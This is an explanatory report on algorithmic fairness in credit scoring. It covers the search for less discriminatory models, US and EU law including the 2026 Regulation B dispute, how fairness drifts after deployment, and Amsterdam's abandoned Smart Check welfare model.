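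A lender can search carefully and still reject the model that later proves fairest. When Laufer and colleagues tested random forests on the Adult data, the candidate with the smallest gap on the first set of records also had the smallest gap on the second only 30% to 37% of the time. On German Credit, this happened about 1% of the time or less. Rejecting a model that later looks better is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. If new applications reveal a difference between two models that looked the same during development, the lender has a reason to switch models, but the difference is not a reason to blame it for its original choice.

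Missing outcomes make an alternative model's accuracy harder to check than its approval rates. Suppose the lender uses Model 1 and considers switching to Model 2, and the two models' mistakes don't overlap. Model 2 would approve 100 people whom Model 1 refuses. On average 60 of them would repay, which is why the two models earn the same, but the lender has no record of this. Model 2 would earn 720 units if none of the 100 repaid and 920 if all of them did.

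A lender can sometimes find a better model without knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. Liu and colleagues developed a test of whether any possible pattern of repayment by these applicants would make the current rule efficient. If none would, their method constructs an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and doesn't widen the gap in approval rates, whatever the missing outcomes are.

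### How much accuracy to give up

Whether a model counts as an alternative also depends on how much it is allowed to cost the lender. If a lender with exact scores switched to Model 2, it would cut the gap from 20 to 14 points but lose 20 units, or 2.3% of its earnings. Model 2 would not qualify under Laufer and colleagues' definition, which requires an alternative to be at least as accurate as the original.

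Regulators have taken different positions on how much extra cost a firm must accept to use a less discriminatory alternative. Hays and colleagues report that in 2020 the US housing department said firms did not have to accept "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said that an alternative does not fail just because it costs somewhat more. Court decisions suggest a middle position, in which a lender can reject an alternative for a large cost but not for a small one, though no official figure defines a large cost.

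A rule that allows no loss of accuracy is hard to justify, because estimates of accuracy are uncertain. If a test on 2,000 applicants shows accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so a difference of a tenth of a point may be due to chance. The argument for allowing a larger loss is as much moral as statistical, because the lender would have to pay for a smaller disparity.

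### What American lenders do

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Every interviewee at a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team. Lenders typically rate each model by risk and focus most on those used to approve or price loans. Reviewers check the inputs for protected attributes and proxies. Some lenders keep a red list of inputs that modellers may not use, a yellow list of inputs that need further review and a green list of inputs with a clear connection to credit.

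For the riskiest models, lenders also measure disparities in outcomes, often with the adverse impact ratio. They mostly test for race and sex, although the law protects other characteristics too. One lender compared each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate and considered a model low-risk if it did not widen the historical differences. This check would miss the redlining lender in the earlier example, whose scores match each group's repayment rate even though they use only the neighbourhood.

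When a test reveals a disparity, most lenders look for a less discriminatory model by dropping one input at a time, even though several participants said this no longer works for complex models. A few lenders train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest one that performs within 1% to 2% of the original.

Many lenders avoid more effective methods because they fear that any use of race or sex in developing a model could count as disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree with this reading of the law. To reduce the risk, lenders often keep such data away from the people who build the models. One firm told its modellers to change a model but did not let them see the test results that showed what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its modellers an automatic bias estimate but limited how often they could use it, to keep them from inferring group membership. Some lenders'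 lawyers were comfortable with using group data only to choose between finished models.

The fair lending team advises business executives, who make the decision and can reject an alternative and accept the legal risk. The executives also decide how much performance the lender will give up, and at several companies they would give up none. One participant described modellers who argued that a difference of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

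Participants said that regulators' examinations influenced their work more than the threat of lawsuits did. Examiners inspect lenders regularly, whether or not anyone has complained, and lenders expect examiners to ask for evidence that they searched for less discriminatory models. A lawsuit requires a refused applicant to suspect discrimination and then prove it, usually with data that only the lender has. Employers face no comparable routine inspection, as the federal employment regulator relies almost entirely on complaints.

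Examinations did not always lead to fairer models. Some lenders mainly wanted paperwork that would satisfy the examiner, and one often didn't test models built on standard credit data because it was confident it could justify them. The interviews may give too favourable a picture. Black and colleagues found participants through their own contacts and referrals, and did not interview anyone from smaller lenders or state regulators.

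### The dispute over American credit law

Since those interviews, federal regulators have largely abandoned this kind of supervision. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The CFPB said in a memo that it would not pursue cases based solely on statistical evidence. The regulator of national banks removed references to disparate impact from its guidance and postponed its upcoming fair lending examinations, according to Cooley. The CFPB's new version of Regulation B, in force since 21 July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise disparate impact claims.

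The CFPB's main argument is that the Act's wording, unlike that of some other antidiscrimination laws, does not provide for disparate impact, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. The employment statute, for instance, also forbids certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" employees because of race. The credit statute has no such phrase and forbids discrimination "on the basis of" a protected attribute. Winthrop's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B* reports a further argument, that the Supreme Court has not held that disparate impact claims are available under every antidiscrimination law.

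Opponents point out that from 1977 the regulation stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" to apply. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* says that Congress, courts and regulators consistently supported this view for 50 years. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

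Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The first was filed in Washington on 27 May 2026. Its plaintiffs include two nonprofit organisations and two consultancies that work on fair lending, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). They argue that the rule is arbitrary, contradicts the statute and exceeds the CFPB's authority, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They also argue that the way the acting director was appointed makes the rule invalid. The National Law Review describes further procedural objections, including that the CFPB allowed too little time for comments and did not properly assess the effects on consumers and small businesses.

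The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations filed the second suit on 29 October 2026, in federal court in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) sets out their case on behalf of one of the organisations representing them. They argue that discrimination persists, sometimes in new forms involving AI, and that the CFPB is removing a tool still needed against it. They also challenge new limits on special purpose credit programmes, which lend to groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies.

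The plaintiffs' evidence that disparities persist supports their policy argument, but it does not establish what the Act means. The CFPB's argument from the Act's wording is serious because the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact, but lower courts have consistently read it that way. Since 2024, federal courts have had to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading, so neither the old regulation nor the new one is decisive. In the meantime, the Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

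The new regulation still prohibits disparate treatment, including deliberately using a neutral input as a proxy to favour or disadvantage a group. This could discourage lenders from searching for less discriminatory models. If a lender chooses a model because more members of group B would qualify, a refused applicant from group A might claim that the lender intended to favour group B.

### Housing and state law

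Mortgage lenders have a separate reason to keep searching for less discriminatory models: the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, and a regulator can't overturn that decision by changing its own rules. State laws can also apply to other kinds of credit. New Jersey's attorney general, for example, issued guidance on algorithmic discrimination in January 2025.

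Massachusetts has enforced its law against a lender that used AI. In July 2025, its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company that had allegedly failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which allegedly put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Like the redlining lender's neighbourhood score, this input made an applicant's assessment depend partly on other people's records. Earnest agreed to set up a system for overseeing and testing its models. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the input was justified or what alternative Earnest should have used.

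### Credit scoring under the EU AI Act

The European Union prohibits discrimination and also regulates how developers build and document models. Its AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The requirements for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

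Developers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. A lender must assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Liu and colleagues warn that the accuracy requirement is hard to check when outcomes are missing, because figures based only on approved borrowers can make a system look more accurate than it is.

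Testing for bias may require data that European privacy law normally restricts, such as race, religion or health. The AI Act allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, including artificial or anonymised records, would not suffice. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations, delete it once they have corrected the bias, and document why they needed it. Sex and age are not in this specially protected category, so lenders can test for disparities by sex or age under the ordinary privacy rules.

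This permission removes one obstacle that American lenders face, but a European lender that has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity must still collect or estimate it. The Act sets no maximum gap in approval rates and does not explicitly require a search for less discriminatory models. The closest equivalent to such a requirement is in the EU's equality directives on race and sex. They allow a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A lender would find it hard to call its model necessary if an equally accurate one with a smaller disparity were available.

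## Whether a corrected model stays fair in use

A lender corrects its model using past records, then applies it to new applicants. Suppose the lender in the worked example has adopted equal opportunity in the cheapest way, by approving only 54% of group A's middle applicants. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 85%. The table shows what happens to these rates if the lender keeps this rule but one condition changes.

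| Change | A: true positive rate | B: true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Another 200 people in group B apply, all with a score of 0.3 | 85% | 77.3% |
| A downturn cuts the middle applicants' chance of repaying from 0.6 to 0.4 in both groups | 87.7% | 82.7% |
| 100 people in group B raise their score from 0.3 to 0.6 without becoming safer | 85% | 90% |
| Staff override the model and refuse one in ten of group B's middle applicants | 85% | 81% |

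In the second row, the lender treats every earlier applicant as before. The rate falls because group B now contains 660 people who would repay, and the lender still approves only 510 of them. The cheapest way to restore equality would be to refuse about 97 more people in group A. The downturn affects the middle applicants in both groups equally, but it creates a gap because more of group B's repayers come from the middle.

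### Other states and other years

A model adjusted to be fair in one place may not be fair in another. The best-known evidence comes from American census surveys. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained models to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and adjusted the thresholds to equalise the rate of favourable predictions between racial groups in one state. When they applied the same model and thresholds to other states, the gap often returned. The adjustment also reduced accuracy by different amounts, from less than 1 percentage point in some states to nearly 5 in others.

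Fairness varied much less over time than between places. A national model from 2014 that met demographic parity still met it in every year through 2018, although its accuracy fell slightly. The economy grew steadily in those years, so this result is little evidence of how fair the model would be in a recession.

A credit study suggests that a recession might matter more. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) reports racial gaps of 1 to 3 points in approval rates and 1 to 8 points in true positive rates, depending on the test year. The gaps changed most in 2020 and 2021, the test years in which the researchers simulated a recession. Recalibrating the model reduced the average approval gap by 2.6 points with no change in AUC. This reduction is nearly as large as the biggest approval gap the study reports, so the estimate needs confirmation.

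Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, tried to train for such changes in advance. Their starting point is that the overall approval rate depends on the mix of groups:

overall rate = A's rate + B's share of applicants × (B's rate − A's rate).

In the original worked example, the lender approves 80% of applicants when the two groups are equal in size, but would approve 72% if group B made up 90% of applicants. If the overall rate stays the same for every mix, the two groups' rates must be equal. The STABLE method therefore trains 30 simple models on the same records, reweighted for each model to a different mix of groups. It then combines them with some auxiliary models so that the overall rate stays close to a target.

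The models were trained on Californian data, with a fairness budget of 0.01 (roughly a 1-point gap), and tested in 11 other states. The table gives the results for demographic parity. Drift is the largest difference in any state between the overall rate of favourable predictions and its target.

| Method | Accuracy | Average gap between groups | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
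| Reductions | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| Post-processing | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty, an earlier method for changing populations | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

STABLE kept the overall rate closer to its target than any other method. Its gap between groups was no smaller than that of ordinary post-processing, but its equal opportunity gap was 2.2 points, compared with 5.7. The theory assumes that only the proportions of the groups change, while people within each group stay the same. Real states also differ in other ways, which is why a model held to a gap of about 1 point in California had a gap of 5 points elsewhere.

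Some apparent changes in a model's fairness are only sampling noise. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) describes an experiment that trained 10,000 models, each on a new sample of 1,000 home-equity credit records. Measured fairness varied widely between models, although the underlying population never changed.

### Applicants who adapt

Penn and Patty distinguish people who change how they appear to a model from people who change what they do. An applicant who pays bills on time for a year may become a safer borrower. An applicant who moves a debt to an account the lender can't see only looks safer, like the 100 people in the table who raised their scores.

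Training a model to resist small changes in its inputs does not make it fair. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested this on the Adult income data by altering numerical inputs, such as working hours and capital gains, in whatever direction caused the most errors. The table shows their results for a neural network. A positive gap favours men.

| Training | Inputs | Balanced accuracy | Gap in favourable predictions | Gap in true positive rates |
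|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Original | 78.3% | 18.6 points | 8.0 points |
| Ordinary | Altered | 62.8% | 24.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Robust | Altered | 74.2% | 18.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Robust, with a limit on the gap | Altered | 71.1% | 9.6 points | −9.8 points |

Robust training prevented most of the damage but left the original gap in place. Adding a limit halved the gap in favourable predictions, but among people who really had high incomes, it replaced men's advantage with one of about the same size for women. A developer who checked only the gap in favourable predictions would have missed this. The altered inputs included age, which no applicant can change, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real borrowers would behave.

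### When a loan harms the borrower

A fairness criterion can also change the people it is meant to protect. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled what one round of lending does to borrowers' credit scores. In their simulations, repaying a loan adds 75 points and defaulting removes 150. A borrower who repays with probability p can therefore expect a change of

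75p − 150(1 − p).

A loan changes the borrower's score by an average of +52.5 points for someone with a 0.9 chance of repaying, −15 for someone at 0.6 and −82.5 for someone at 0.3. The average change is positive only if the chance of repaying is above two-thirds. In the worked example, the effect on group B's scores depends on how many people the lender approves, starting with the safest.

| Approved in group B | Average change across the group |
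|---|---|
| 300 | +15.8 points |
| 700 (the lender's original rule) | +9.8 points |
| 818 | 0 |
| 900 (group A's approval rate) | −6.8 points |
| 1,000 | −15 points |

Under demographic parity, the lender in the example cuts group A's approval rate to 70% and leaves group B's alone, so the average change in group B's credit scores stays the same. But if group A had more than twice as many applicants as group B, it would be cheaper for the lender to raise group B's rate to 90%, and group B's average credit score would fall. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that demographic parity is most likely to cause such harm when the disadvantaged group is small.

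Applied to the 2003 credit scores of Black and white borrowers, the model predicted that demographic parity would lower the average score of Black borrowers if a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned. Equal opportunity would have about the same effect as maximising profit. If the ratio were ten to one, neither criterion would lower the average. A lender that strict refuses many people who would probably repay, so it can approve more of them before the harm outweighs the benefit. The same applies if the lender underestimates a group's ability to repay.

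The 75 and 150 points are assumed rather than measured, and a credit score is only part of a person's welfare. In the model, refusal also does no harm. A loan can pay for training that leads to a better job, and a refused applicant may turn to a more expensive lender. If refusal were as harmful as losing 20 points, the middle applicants would be better off with a loan, because borrowing lowers their scores by only 15 points on average. A loan would leave someone with a 0.3 chance of repaying better off only if its other benefits were worth more than 82.5 points.

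Lending can also benefit the lender later. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare lending rules by the population each one produces instead of by past data. They prove that a fairer rule can leave both the lender and the applicants better off, even if it looks more expensive at first. This happens if the rule never lowers any group's approval rate, and if approving disadvantaged applicants at the lender's break-even point leads to lower future costs for the lender than refusing them. For example, a borrower who repays may return as a safer customer, and the lender can refuse to lend again to one who defaults.

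The result comes from a model and simulated changes to credit scores, not from real lending. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender that cares only about accuracy can gain when borrowers' finances deteriorate so much that their defaults become easier to predict.

### Learning from people the lender would refuse

Decisions also shape the records that later models learn from. Liu and colleagues cite research on predictive policing, in which police watch high-crime neighbourhoods more closely and record more crime there, which gives them a reason to watch even more closely. In lending, a score that is wrongly low can last indefinitely, because the people it excludes never get a loan they could repay.

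Lending to some of these people breaks the loop. If the lender makes 100 loans to people in group B who score 0.3, it loses 40 units on average if the score is right. If 60% of such people would actually repay, it earns 20 units and learns that lending to all 300 would earn 60 units in each later round. But the experiment can also harm the borrowers. If the score is right, 70 of the 100 default, while any benefit goes mostly to later applicants. Valdrighi and colleagues note a similar ethical objection to deciding bail by a coin toss.

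### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam followed much of the standard advice on fairness and still could not produce a welfare model it trusted. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the attempt, based on an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and data on its decisions.

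The model, Smart Check, was meant to replace the caseworkers who choose which welfare applications to investigate. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing, and an investigation could delay payments that people urgently needed. Developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each person, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The city wanted people from different groups to be equally likely to face a wrongful investigation. This is close to equal opportunity in lending, because a wrongful investigation corresponds to refusing a loan to someone who would repay it.

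The first tests, in May 2022, showed that leaving out the protected attributes had not prevented bias. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

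The developers then reweighted the training data so that non-Western applicants with significant errors in their applications counted for less and Western applicants with such errors counted for more. The reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates, and internal tests suggested that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The live pilot began in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, all of which caseworkers also reviewed. The model flagged more people than caseworkers did, although the city had designed it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed, so the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not tested for.

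The investigation does not establish why the bias reversed. The training data covered people whom the city had already chosen to investigate, and they may have differed from ordinary applicants. The reweighting may have overcorrected, and chance may also have contributed. If the pilot had included 800 people from each of two groups, and the model had wrongly flagged about 10% of them, the groups' rates would have had to differ by more than about 3 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

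The project's manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but conceded that the city could not be sure the model was not discriminating. In November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a model with so much bias. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project from the start, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. After the pilot ended, the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions had shown a bias similar to the live model's, so the unequal treatment continued.

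### What monitoring can detect

Amsterdam could compare its model with caseworkers within months. A lender needs much longer to evaluate its model, because the usual definition of default takes 18 to 24 months to apply. Until then, it can monitor applications, scores, approval rates and staff overrides if it records both the model's recommendation and the final decision.

Lenders commonly track changes in applicants with the population stability index (PSI). It divides applicants into bands and adds up, over all the bands,

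(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share).

The gap in true positive rates can grow even when the index stays below 0.1, a level that a common rule of thumb treats as unimportant. When another 200 people in group B apply with scores of 0.3, the gap grows from zero to 7.7 percentage points, but the index is only 0.03 for all applicants and 0.06 for group B. The index can also be high when nothing is wrong. *CredWise* (2026) reports a value of 0.33 for the share of borrowers' credit limits in use, but cautions that such a change does not by itself prove that a model has got worse.

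A more useful check is to estimate each group's true positive rate from the scores:

sum of approved applicants' scores / sum of all applicants' scores.

For group B with its 200 extra applicants, this gives 510 / 660, or 77.3%, so the lender can detect the change as soon as those applicants apply. But the estimate is only as accurate as the scores. In the downturn, the lender would still assume the middle applicants had a 0.6 chance of repaying, and the formula would give 85% for both groups.

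The lender has to wait for repayments to detect the effect of a downturn. Missed payments in the first few months give an early warning but can be misleading, as short-run profit was at the British lender that Dobbie and colleagues studied.

Once enough loans are complete, the lender can check calibration and predictive parity among its borrowers and correct the scores. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) tests recalibrating a loan-default model every year on the previous year's borrowers. Such a correction always lags behind the economy, and a good overall result can hide errors in a small group. With 100 completed loans at a given score, a lender could easily detect a fall in repayment from 60% to 40%, but not a fall to 55%.

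Even complete repayment records cover only the people the lender approved. The lender therefore has to keep making some test loans to people it would normally refuse, and wait another 18 to 24 months for the results.
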